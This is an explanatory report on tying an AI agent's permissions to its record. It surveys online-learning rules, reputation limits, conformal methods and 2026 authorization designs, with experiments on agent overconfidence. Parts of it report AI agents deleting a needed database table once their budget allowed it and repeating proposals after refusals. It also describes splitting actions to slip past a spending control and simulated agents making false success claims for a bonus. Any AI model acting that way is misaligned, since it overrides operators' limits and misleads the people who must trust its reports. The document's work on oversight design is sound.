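Suppose the online shop splits 100 units between planners X and Y each round, and a planner that fails wastes its whole share. For five rounds, a standard choice is η = √(ln 2/5), or about 0.37, so each failure multiplies a planner's weight by about 0.69.

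| Round | X's budget | Y's budget | Planner that fails | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | Y | 50 |
| 2 | 59 | 41 | Y | 41 |
| 3 | 68 | 32 | X | 68 |
| 4 | 59 | 41 | Y | 41 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 | Y | 32 |

The shop loses 232 units in all, and in the sixth round X would get 75 units and Y 25. An even split would have lost 250 units, X alone 100 and Y alone 400. The regret is the shop's loss minus the best planner's loss, here 132 units. According to *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019), with N planners, T rounds and η = √(ln N/T), the expected regret is at most √(2T ln N) times the budget for one round, whatever the sequence of losses.

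Over five rounds, that limit is 263 of the 500 units at stake, which is a weak guarantee. Over 1,000 rounds, it is less than 4% of the total budget for two planners and less than 10% for 100. The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) tracks the sum of all the weights. Every loss to the shared budget shrinks the sum, but the sum can't fall below the best planner's weight, which shrinks only with that planner's own losses.

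*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that this limit is often pessimistic. An operator who always gives everything to the planner with the best record may do better in easy cases, but has no protection in hard ones. If planners X and Y take turns failing, the operator may choose the one about to fail every time, although each fails only half the time.

Hedge needs a loss for every planner in every round. If the operator sees results only from the planner it picked, it needs one of the extensions in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which use Hedge as a component. The guarantee is also only relative to the best planner in the group, so if all the planners are bad, the shop loses nearly as much as the least bad one. The operator can guard against this by treating "make no changes" as another planner.

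### Wealth as influence

In a prediction market, traders who bet well have more money for the next bet, so they move the price further. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a market in which every trader follows the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth. A trader who puts the probability of success at p, when the market price implies a lower probability m, stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on success.

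Imagine two planners with 50 units each. One forecasts a 90% chance that a change will survive, and the other forecasts 60%. The market price is the average of the forecasts, weighted by wealth, so it is 75%. The first planner stakes 30 units on success and the second stakes 10 units on failure. If the change survives, they end up with 60 and 40 units. If it fails, they end up with 20 and 80. In general, a planner's wealth changes as follows:

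after a success: new wealth = old wealth × p/m

after a failure: new wealth = old wealth × (1 − p)/(1 − m)

This is Bayes' rule, with each planner's share of the wealth as the probability that it is the right one to trust. The operator can do the arithmetic in a ledger, without real money or trading.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market's total logarithmic score is worse than the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. With 100 planners that start with equal wealth, the difference is at most 4.6, which is the penalty for giving a 99% chance to one event that then doesn't happen. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, unlike the limit for Hedge.

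Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders and an event that had a 50% chance of happening in each round. Each trader had a fixed, randomly chosen belief about that chance. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those whose beliefs were close to two-thirds. Over 150 rounds, the market price closely followed the observed frequency, although the traders' beliefs never changed.

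The researchers then had the traders stake only a fifth of what the Kelly rule recommends, which is equivalent to each trader giving its own forecast a weight of 20% and the market's 80%. The price now followed recent results, with each result counting half as much after about 17 rounds. Unlike the price in the first market, it never settled, but an operator might accept the extra noise if planners or conditions change often.

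These results assume that traders want their wealth to grow steadily. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a trader who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on any favorable bet. In the ledger, staking everything means forecasting 100%. An operator who trains a planner to seek the largest expected budget therefore encourages it to exaggerate its forecasts. One failure after a forecast of 100% would reduce the planner's wealth to zero, and no later success could restore it.

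### Newcomers and false identities

If every new planner starts with some influence, anyone who can register many planners can gain influence without skill. *Anduin* (2026) shows how cheap this can be in a marketplace for AI agents. If the marketplace ranks agents by how many different buyers have paid them, a dishonest seller can invent buyers, make a tiny payment from each and rise as high in the ranking as it likes. Ranking agents by the amount paid instead doesn't help, because the seller is paying itself.

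Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the influence limiter, a defense they first published in 2007 for websites that predict whether a user will like an item. Contributors act one after another, and each can change the current prediction. Once the user rates the item, the system calculates how much each change reduced or increased the error. The system caps the worst-case harm from a contributor's next change at the net good that contributor has done so far plus a starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of false identities the system should withstand and c is the total harm it can tolerate from them.

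Suppose the shop measures harm as an increase in the Brier score, with c = 1 and n = 100. The current forecast for a change is 60%, and a new agent says 90%. The agent's allowance is 0.01, so the operator moves the forecast only to 60.8%, which would use up the allowance if the change failed. If the change survives, the allowance grows by about 0.007, and the agent can move the next forecast further. After nine such successes in a row, its tenth forecast counts in full.

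The drawback is that the shop mostly ignores nine good forecasts. Because a successful newcomer's allowance grows by roughly two-thirds with each early success, guarding against 10,000 identities instead of 100 would require only about nine more successes. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the information lost from each honest contributor grows at most with the logarithm of n/c.

They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case, since it takes many ratings to tell an informed contributor from a lucky guesser. So no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false identities. The operator of a few known planners can avoid much of this loss by controlling who may register a planner. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a different protocol, for users deciding whether to deal with one another. Its worst-case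 loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users.

The limiter counts only the immediate effect of each move. Resnick and Sami list attackers who make moves to mislead later contributors as an open problem.

### Adjusting the range of a forecast

With only one planner, the operator can require more caution when the planner's past errors are larger. Suppose the shop's agent forecasts a range for how long a page will take to load after a change, and may release the change only if the whole range is below two seconds. Wider ranges reduce its authority because fewer changes meet that limit. Conformal inference sets the width from past errors, for example so that the ranges would have included the actual load time in 90% of past cases. This works as long as new cases resemble old ones.

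Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that condition by adjusting the range after every outcome. Let a be the share of past errors that the range may leave uncovered. For a target of 10%,

new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a from 10% to 9.55% and so widens the next range. It takes nine hits to undo that.

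Whatever the data, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most about 181/T after T forecasts. That allows a difference of 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof relies on the range becoming infinite when a falls below zero, so that it can't miss. With an infinite range, the shop's agent couldn't release anything.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in the prices of 12 stocks. They show four where ordinary ranges clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges' coverage differed from 90% by about as much as would be expected from chance alone. Gibbs and Candès also predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US election, ordered roughly from east to west. The ordinary method's coverage dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near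 90%.

Coverage strayed much further from 90% when Gibbs and Candès measured errors in the stock forecasts without dividing by the expected size of the swing. The method also needs each outcome before the next forecast, so the operator would have to adapt it for the shop's fourteen-day tests. Their results on coverage over shorter periods assumed, among other things, that the operator never refits the forecasting model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that assumption and two others.

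### Adjusting the decision itself

A wide range can stop a planner for no good reason, because the uncertainty may not affect the decision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore skip the range and adjust the planner's boldness, λ, according to its losses:

new λ = old λ + η × (tolerated loss − actual loss)

The operator could use this for the agent's daily budget. Let the loss be 1 on a day when the agent's changes cause a fault and 0 on any other day, with a tolerance of 5% and η = €1,000. A clean day then raises the budget by €50, and a day with a fault lowers it by €950. If the agent starts with €1,000 and causes no faults once its budget reaches zero, it can cause faults on at most 0.05t + 2 of the first t days, or 7 of the first 100, no matter how bad it is. This limit holds because the budget can't fall far below zero, so the total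 cuts can't be much more than the starting budget plus the total raises.

The guarantee requires that a safe setting exist. Lekeufack and colleagues allow that setting to take several steps to work, which loosens the limit. If faults from old changes kept appearing indefinitely, there would be no limit.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot crossed a busy area in one video of real pedestrians. The rule was meant to keep the robot at least two meters from the nearest person on average by adjusting how strongly it avoided people.

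| Method | Time to cross | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |
| Adaptive ranges, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, in all three |
| Adjusted boldness, slowest setting | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusted boldness, three faster settings | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | No |

The robot with adaptive ranges sometimes stopped because the ranges blocked every path, and pedestrians then walked into it. Stopping isn't necessarily safe for a robot in a crowd. The faster settings did well, but they were tested on only one video.

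Lekeufack and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of a robot picking items off a conveyor belt. The rule adjusted the belt's speed and kept failed grasps to 5%, performing about as well as a method given the true failure rates. In a trading simulation with a tolerated loss of 25% a year, the rule kept losses at that level whether the forecasts were slightly useful or slightly worse than useless.

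The trading result shows that a planner with no skill can use up the whole tolerance and gain nothing, because the rule raises boldness whenever losses are below the tolerance. Lekeufack and colleagues say they do not guarantee usefulness, so the operator needs a separate test of whether the planner's work is useful.

### Robots that widen their safety margins

A robot can also judge its predictions by how well they explain what a person has just done. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which people usually take the most direct route to a goal. The chance of a step is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is higher for more direct steps. The model predicts a narrow path when β is high and treats every direction as about equally likely when β is near zero. The robot starts with about ten possible values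 of β and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step.

A simplified case has two values of β and five directions. The confident version gives the direct step an 80% chance and each other step 5%, and the doubtful version gives each step 20%. If the two versions start equally likely, one direct step raises the probability of the confident version to 80%. A sideways step brings it back to 50%, and a second lowers it to 20%. The predicted positions then spread out, and the robot keeps further away because it rejects any point on its path where the chance of a collision is above 1%.

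Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying among them. They compared a drone using the adaptive method with one whose confidence was fixed at a high level and one whose confidence was fixed at a low level. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed similarly. When people stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them and still reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

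The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. To save time, the robot takes the risk at the most dangerous moment on a path as its estimate for the whole path. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it. They also assume that people don't react to the robot.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a faster version on a real robot in a room with up to five people. It could update its predictions for one person 125 times a second. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predicted positions filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. They attribute the remaining near-misses to tracking errors and a poor fit between the model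 and the people. People also changed course in response to the robot, so its actions affected the outcomes it was predicting.

### A single ruinous action

An average can look fine even when one action does enormous damage. The shop's daily rule limits the number of days with faults, but it counts a lost customer database the same as a misspelled price. The simulated robot kept an average distance of almost four meters and still came within 1.3 meters of somebody. Resnick and Sami also say they limit net damage, not the damage to any one item, so a contributor with a long helpful record could undo much of its good work with a single action.

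The usual answer is to add hard caps that stay fixed however good the planner's record is. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines conformal decision theory with control barrier functions, which exclude any command that would take a robot outside a defined safe region. The shop could forbid any action that might lose more than €5,000 and require a person's approval for anything it can't reverse.

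A budget needs a cap too. After 200 clean days, the shop's rule would have raised the agent's budget from €1,000 to €11,000. If the operator capped spending at €2,000 but let the budget recorded in the ledger keep rising, the agent could cause faults nine days in a row without losing any spending power. It is better to cap the recorded budget itself, and the limit on faulty days still holds because the cap only removes some of the raises.

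### Winning authority back

A planner with little authority produces few results, so it may be unable to show that it has improved. In the shop's version of the influence limiter, a newcomer whose first forecast fails loses its whole allowance and can never earn more. Wang and Pfeiffer built the same difficulty into their simulations, where choosing one urn revealed nothing about the others.

A restricted planner can regain authority through shadow forecasts. It keeps forecasting the results of actions that engineers or other planners take, but has no say in them. The operator scores these forecasts as usual and hides them from whoever makes the decision, which also prevents the planner from steering the choice toward options that are easy to predict.

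Even with full information, recovery can be slow. Suppose planner Y has failed 20 more times than X under the five-round version of Hedge, and so gets less than 0.1 of the 100 units. If Y then stops failing and X fails half the time, Y needs about 40 rounds to reach the same share as X. If the operator always keeps Y's weight high enough to give it at least five units, Y needs only about 16 rounds, but it also keeps those five units while it is still failing.

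Shadow forecasts test whether a planner can predict, but not whether it chooses well. Engineers may also avoid the actions the planner would have proposed. It is sensible to start with shadow forecasts, then allow a small budget for reversible actions, and raise that budget only if the results are good.

### Skill in one kind of task

A good average can hide poor results in one kind of work, as with the agent whose record consisted mostly of easy text edits. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge a similar problem with their method, which can miss too often in some conditions and too rarely in others even when its long-run miss rate is right.

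Operators can keep a separate budget for each type of task, so that an agent that does well at text edits doesn't gain authority over payments. But each new budget needs its own evidence. Under the shop's daily rule, every budget allows two faulty days beyond the tolerated 5%, so 20 budgets would allow 40 such days. Operators therefore face a tradeoff, because a weakness may go unnoticed in a broad category, while many narrow ones take a long time to gather evidence on. Resnick and Sami list a version of this as an open problem, which is how to safely combine records from several users when setting a contributor's limits. Until somebody solves it, it seems wise to separate tasks by how much harm a failure could do, and to start each dangerous type with a small budget even if the agent has done well elsewhere.

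## What simulations show about permission rules for AI agents

Anyone applying budget rules to language-model agents must decide which evidence counts and which permissions depend on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a way to describe the permissions. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and treats the level as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities. Several proposals from 2026 add rules for moving an agent from one level to another.

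The evidence for these rules is thin. Most of the tests are small and use constructed data, such as random numbers that represent an agent's condition or file changes written to break a particular rule. Three of the six studies below ran language models, but none of those three tested a rule that raises or lowers a model's authority based on its record.

### Fast cuts and slow promotions

The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, is meant to cut an agent's authority quickly and restore it slowly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, start from three readings between 0 and 1, for trust in the agent, the stability of its operation and the risk of its situation. At each interval, they combine the readings into a score:

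readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. The policy then applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, cut the level at once to the one that matches the new score.
- If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level, count one good reading. After three in a row, raise the level by one and restart the count.
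- Otherwise, keep the level and reset the count to zero.

Suppose the online shop's agent has a trust reading of 0.8, stability of 0.9 and risk of 0.2. Its score is 0.63, which puts it at level 3. If a faulty update changes trust to 0.5, stability to 0.7 and risk to 0.7, the score drops to 0.32 and the agent falls straight to level 1. To return to level 2, it needs three scores in a row of at least 0.40.

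Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated sequences of readings, each 100 intervals long. Conditions collapsed at interval 40 and began to improve at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that requires three readings in a row to raise or lower the level by one. TRAP cut authority in the same interval as the collapse, and the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP first raised authority an average of 10.7 intervals after conditions began to improve, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

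TRAP's faster recovery is a limited advantage because it covers only the first step up. Both rules set the same conditions for a promotion, so the difference comes mainly from the level at which each agent starts. In the shop's example, the symmetric rule would lower the agent only to level 2, because 0.32 isn't far enough below the next cut-off. The agent would then need a score of 0.55 to rise, whereas an agent at level 1 needs only 0.40. TRAP was faster in 34 of the 99 sequences that allow a comparison and equally fast in the other 65. It also gave 56% of its promotions while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule.

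The researchers then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. For each rule, the table shows the number of intervals in which authority was above the level that matched the score, out of the 20 before conditions began to improve.

| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
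| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

In the two slowest declines, TRAP did slightly worse than never changing the level. This is because the algorithm can cut the level only if the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval (line 3 of the published version). When the decline took ten intervals, the largest single drop in any sequence was 0.094, so TRAP always went on to its last rule and left the level unchanged. If the shop's agent slid from 0.63 to 0.32 in ten equal steps, it would still be at level 3.

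A lower limit would catch some of these declines, but it would still miss any that were slow enough, and random variation in the readings would cause more false alarms. Sequential tests such as CUSUM avoid the problem by adding up evidence across results. Shihab and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, keeping the immediate cut and adding a second trigger that would lower the level whenever the score is low, however slowly it fell.

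Because the policy often keeps the old level, two agents in the same condition can have different levels of authority. In one constructed case, both agents ended with a score of 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3 because their histories differed. An operator therefore can't tell an agent's current condition from its level alone.

The researchers chose the weights and cut-offs without fitting them to data, and the six levels granted no actual permissions. A simulation like this can expose a flaw in a rule's logic, as it did here, but it can't measure how often real agents deteriorate slowly.

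### Checks that a good score can't offset

In a weighted score, good readings can also offset a serious problem. Under TRAP's formula, an agent with perfect trust and stability still scores 0.6 at maximum risk, which is enough for level 3. Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that no score should offset a failed mandatory check. His proposal, the Runtime Assurance Contract, lets an agent act only if every applicable check has passed, and treats an unknown result as a failure.

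The checks include whether the action is within the agent's limits, whether its information is current, and whether a qualified reviewer is available in time. For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an outdated list must first refresh the list. If the order also needs a clinician's approval and no clinician can respond before the deadline, the agent must wait or stop.

Zabolotnii compared this rule with a weighted score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a fault, such as a hidden password, a path leading outside the permitted folders, or a change that disables a test. The other half were similar but harmless. The weighted score came from an example in a software vendor's documentation and used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for three warning signals, with a refusal limit of 0.6. No single signal could reach that limit,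 so a file containing a password would score only 0.30.

The score rule wrongly let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked, and all 24 that should have gone to a reviewer. The mandatory checks let through none of the 63. They initially missed 7 of the 24 review cases. After Zabolotnii improved the detectors behind them, they missed none, but this retest used the same cases that had exposed the gaps.

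When he adjusted the weights and limit with the results in view, the score rule made the same decision as the mandatory checks on every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens. If each signal is simply on or off, and each one appears alone in at least one case, the two rules always agree if and only if

refusal limit ≤ smallest weight

Any one signal is then enough to cause a refusal, so the score works as a set of mandatory checks. The proof doesn't cover signals that vary by degree, such as a monitor's estimate that an action is 40% likely to be harmful.

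Both rules failed when the detectors missed a fault. A language model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the detectors or the earlier cases, and 79 of them contained faults. The mandatory checks and the adjusted score let through the same 35 faulty cases. Some of these were arguably not failures, such as obvious placeholder passwords that the detector ignores by design. Zabolotnii set such cases aside and counted 16 misses among the 62 faults that the detectors were supposed to catch, or 26%. For an operator with sensible limits, better detectors would probably matter more than the choice between these two rules.

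The contract also requires a new approval if the action, its context or the rules change after a reviewer has agreed. In 18 hand-written sequences, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while a version that accepted outdated approvals gave the intended result in 13. That test shows only that the software follows its specification. In a later test with 72 simulated attempts to merge code, an ordinary program with the same checks and memory did exactly as well as the contract.

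### Paying for each action from a reserve

Mandatory checks apply to actions one at a time, so an agent could pass every check and still expose the shop to a large total loss. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) limits the total by treating each action like an insured risk. Before an action, the control software estimates how much more the shop could lose from it than from a fixed safe alternative, and adds a margin. If the remaining reserve covers this amount, the action goes ahead and the software deducts the amount from the reserve. Otherwise the software takes the safe alternative, such as logging a proposed deletion or drafting a refund for a person to approve.

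Suppose the shop gives its agent a reserve of €1,000, and the agent makes changes priced at €300 and €500. A third change priced at €300 would exceed the remaining €200, even if the first two went perfectly. Chen's software records actual losses but doesn't yet use them to adjust prices or return unused reserve, so a good record doesn't restore the agent's authority.

Chen proves that total losses will stay within the total reserved, with a chosen probability, if the amount reserved for each action is likely enough to cover that action's loss. To get 95% over 100 actions, the operator can require each amount to cover its action's loss with a probability of 99.95%, since the chances of failure then add up to at most 5%. Chen left a full check of whether the amounts the software sets meet this requirement for later work.

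Chen's Authority Frontier is a curve showing how much of the agent's proposed authority the software releases at each size of reserve. Releasing half of it required a reserve of 289 units in a simulation of customer refunds, 576 and 1,014 for recorded retail and airline tasks, and 6,457 for database work. The required reserve rose roughly with the difficulty of undoing the most serious actions. An operator can use the curve to see what a given reserve would permit, but the units depend on Chen's assumptions about losses.

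In 360 recorded database runs, a reserve of 5,250 prevented every loss. A reserve of 6,500 was large enough to let the agents delete a table, whether or not that was wise. They did so in 53% of the runs, and the average loss was $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 lost with no control.

Chen also tested three language models, since superseded, on a real database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a reserve of 500, the software prevented the loss in every run. This was almost guaranteed, because it priced the deletion at about 6,400. The models kept trying after their first refusal, making between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced proposals on average. With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Agents with the same authority can therefore expose an operator to different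 losses.

Splitting an action into small parts defeated an early version of the system. It priced a $500 refund at 675 and refused it when the reserve was 500, but it priced ten $50 coupons at zero and allowed them all. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and pricing the total before allowing any part of it. The shop's operator would need the same protection for any limit that applies to each change separately.

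### Ladders for personal agents

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, does link authority to a record. The proposal is for personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a memory for months. A ledger tracks each agent's computing budget, and the agent climbs a ladder of permissions:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendars | None |
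| 1 | Write drafts | One review period with verified results |
| 2 | Send messages and invitations | Reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents |
| 3 | Run code and use paid services | Reputation of at least 0.8 and enough budget |
| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete or contact third parties | A person's approval for each action |

After each review period, the operator updates the agent's reputation:

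new reputation = (1 − η) × old reputation + η × latest review score

The review score covers verified success, speed, cost and audit results. If each new review has a weight (η) of 0.2 and an agent's reputation starts at 0.5, three perfect reviews raise it above 0.7 and five raise it above 0.8. A verified incident or a lasting fall in reputation leads to automatic demotion. The agent always needs approval to spend money, however good its record.

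Su simulated 20 sequences of 3,000 tasks. Replacing the ladder with a fixed level 2 reduced the value earned per unit of cost by 48% and the success rate from 81% to 66%. But agents in the simulation couldn't complete tasks that required more authority than they had, so the result mainly shows what an agent loses when its authority is too low. Su reported returns, success rates and false claims of success, which don't show how many harmful incidents the ladder prevented.

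The simulation also illustrates why only verified results should count. When agents earned a bonus for claiming success, their true success rate stayed at about 55%, and a third of their claims were false. These results follow from Su's design, in which the simulated agents overstated their success when nobody checked. In a separate experiment of 240 runs with real language models, claims almost always matched the verified results.

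That experiment tested whether a warning about consequences improves performance, but it didn't test the ladder. Telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. The model completed 87% of tasks with the message and 90% without it. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second attempt after a failure raised the completion rate to 100%. With only 60 tasks in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the warning, but it gives operators little reason to expect that announcing a restriction rule alone will make an agent more careful.

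### Promotion one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) extends the idea of separate budgets for each type of task to permissions, giving an agent a permission level for each skill. The agent first watches a professional work, then writes practice drafts, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally uses the skill alone.

Promotion depends on how often a person has to correct the agent. The operator divides the agent's outputs into equal batches and calculates the share corrected in each. For most promotions, this share must be lower than three batches earlier and below a fixed limit. If a reliable quality score exists, enough outputs must also earn a passing score. A person then has to authorize the promotion. Demotion happens automatically when corrections become too frequent or the agent's inputs too unfamiliar.

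Under the requirement for improvement, an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An operator could fix this by dropping the requirement once the rate is low enough.

More seriously, a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If an agent makes errors in 10% of its outputs and the reviewer notices half of them, the recorded rate is only 5%. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to check that reviewers catch them. The problem is likely to grow after the agent is promoted, because people then review fewer outputs, and unseen errors don't count towards a demotion.

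In a pilot, Weber and Taneja gave a language model 40 to 60 prompts under each condition, and a second model graded the answers. The average grade was 0.957 on familiar topics and 0.930 on new ones, and it returned to 0.957 when the system changed how it produced answers. The results suggest that grading each type of quality separately can reveal a decline. But the pilot didn't test permission rules, it used one set of source material, and nobody checked the grades against human judgments.

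### When the evidence no longer applies

All the rules so far respond to readings, actions or results. An agent's authority can also stop being justified before anything goes wrong, because conditions no longer resemble those in which the agent proved itself. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether a piece of evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the current situation. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid during a crash, but it is little help in predicting how the agent will trade then.

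Shajari's system records which conditions each piece of evidence depends on. When one of those conditions changes, the system recalculates the agent's authority, up to a maximum set by a person. In one test, the market moved from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one while the agent stayed the same. The limit on each order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could no longer trade live, only propose orders. When the market returned to its earlier state, the agent regained its authority.

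Old approvals can remain after a change to an agent's authority, so the system numbers each version of that authority and attaches the number to every approval. In a test, the system approved an order under version 1 and then reduced the agent's authority, which created version 2. Because the old approval no longer matched, the system rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's color theme did not affect the agent's authority.

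The outcome depended on the policy as well as the evidence. Under a second policy, with the same evidence and the same market change, the agent continued live trading with a $5,000 limit. The operator still has to decide how much risk to accept when the evidence is insufficient.

These software tests used scripted market conditions, so they show that the program follows its rules, but not that it would recognize a real market change or that its list of relevant conditions would be complete. Shajari's design also allows for raising an agent's authority gradually and cutting it based on the agent's behavior, but the experiments tested neither.

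### How the rules compare

| Design | What evidence counts | How authority falls | How it returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy | Readings of trust, stability and risk | At once after a sharp drop, but not after a slow decline | One level after three good readings in a row | The software |
| Runtime Assurance Contract | Results of mandatory checks | At once, for the action that fails | When the check passes or a reviewer resolves the problem | The software, and a reviewer where the policy requires one |
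| Authority Frontier | Estimated loss from each action | With every priced action, good or bad | Only with a new reserve | The software, with people approving some large or external actions |
| Authority ladder | Verified results | After an incident or a lasting fall in reputation | Through good results over several reviews | The software, with a person approving each top-level action |
| Digital Apprentice | Human corrections and, where available, quality scores | When corrections exceed a limit or inputs are too unfamiliar | By meeting the promotion test again | The software demotes; a person must approve promotion |
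| Continuous authorization | Tests of the agent, and whether they still apply | When the system detects a relevant change | When suitable evidence applies again | The software, within a ceiling set by a person |

Most of these designs let software reduce an agent's authority without waiting for a person, which makes sense when a delay could cause harm. They differ more in how an agent regains it. TRAP can promote an agent after three good readings, which may take only minutes, while the Digital Apprentice requires several batches of work and a person's approval. The slower method is safer when a mistake would be hard to reverse, if the person checks more than the correction rate.

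None of the six designs scores the agent's own forecasts and uses the scores to set its authority. The authority ladder uses verified results, and the Digital Apprentice uses corrections. The Authority Frontier depends on forecasts of loss, but the control software, not the agent, makes them. Zabolotnii's design comes closest, because it lets low confidence reduce an agent's authority. It doesn't let high confidence replace a check, which is a sensible precaution because language models are often overconfident.

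Several of these designs could use a forecast record. The shop could add a mandatory check that fails when the evidence against the agent's forecasts reaches 20, or require a minimum Brier skill before a promotion.

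## What experiments show about AI agents predicting their own success

Tying an agent's authority to its forecasts is useful only if the forecasts are informative. Researchers test this by asking an agent for its chance of completing a task, then comparing that forecast with the graded result. In studies from December 2025 to November 2026, agents were almost always too optimistic. Their ability to tell likely successes from likely failures varied much more, depending on the task and on when they gave the forecast. Newer models have since superseded the latest ones named in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

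### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three models on the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change about 100 lines across four files on average. For each model, a second copy that could read the code but not run it estimated the chance of success. It gave one estimate before the work began, others partway through, and another after reviewing the finished patch. In a variant of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

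The table gives the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The Brier scores for these nine sets of forecasts ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. An agent that always said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of them.

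All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished patch than before the work began, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of such small differences. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the forecast before the work was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer of the finished patch found its logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

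Claude's confidence fell as it worked, but the drop was a poor guide to whether it would fail. Its average forecast of success went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The forecast fell by 46 points on the tasks Claude went on to solve and by 38 points on those it failed. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as readily as those that were going to fail.

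### Why looking for bugs helped

Telling reviewers to find bugs changed how they examined the code. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a list. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out and gave the patch a 25% chance.

The instruction lowered Gemini's forecasts by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that both models found real faults, but there were so few successes that the differences could be due to chance. GPT's forecasts fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on working ones, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at spotting failures.

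An operator can produce that kind of general pessimism with arithmetic. A method called Platt scaling uses past results to choose two numbers, a and b, for the formula

ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

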